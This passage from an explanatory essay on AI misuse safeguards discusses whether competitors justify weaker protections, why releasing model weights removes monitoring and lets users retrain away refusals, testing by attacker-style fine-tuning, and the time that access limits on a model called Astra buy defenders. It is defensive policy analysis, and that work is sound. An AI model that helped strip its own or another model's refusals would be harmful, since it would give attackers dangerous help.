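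This argument has some merit, because attackers choose between models just as they choose between weaknesses. If five models can help with the same weapon and four are well protected, attackers will use the fifth, and stronger safeguards on the other four will prevent little. But the argument is weakest for the most capable model. As long as no rival model can give the same help, its safeguards determine nearly all of the risk, and its developer can't justify relaxing them by pointing to competitors.

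### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights. The model then runs on other people's computers, where the developer can't monitor requests, close accounts or make anyone install a fix. Users can also retrain it, which can remove its refusals. Two of OpenAI's three arguments about malicious users, the ones based on monitoring and trusted access, no longer apply to such a model. The third, that users can't get dangerous help out of the model, becomes much harder to support.

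The range of attackers therefore includes anyone with suitable hardware, for as long as copies exist, and they may use techniques that nobody has invented yet. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and its framework calls for a new assessment if the company decides to release weights. Testers should then retrain the model as an attacker might. The most dependable protection is a model that never learned the dangerous ability, for example because the developer removed the relevant material from its training data.

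Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company, and lets independent researchers study it for faults. Releasing the weights of an ordinary model often adds little risk if a similar open model is already available. But that can't justify the first release of a dangerous ability, which can't be undone.

Open models also limit how long a restriction on a closed one is useful. If an open model matches Astra's cyber abilities a year after Astra's release, OpenAI's access limits will have given defenders a year to find and repair flaws before every attacker has the same tool. In cybersecurity that year could be very valuable, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. With biological weapons, a year's delay helps less unless somebody uses it to prepare vaccines, detection and treatment.
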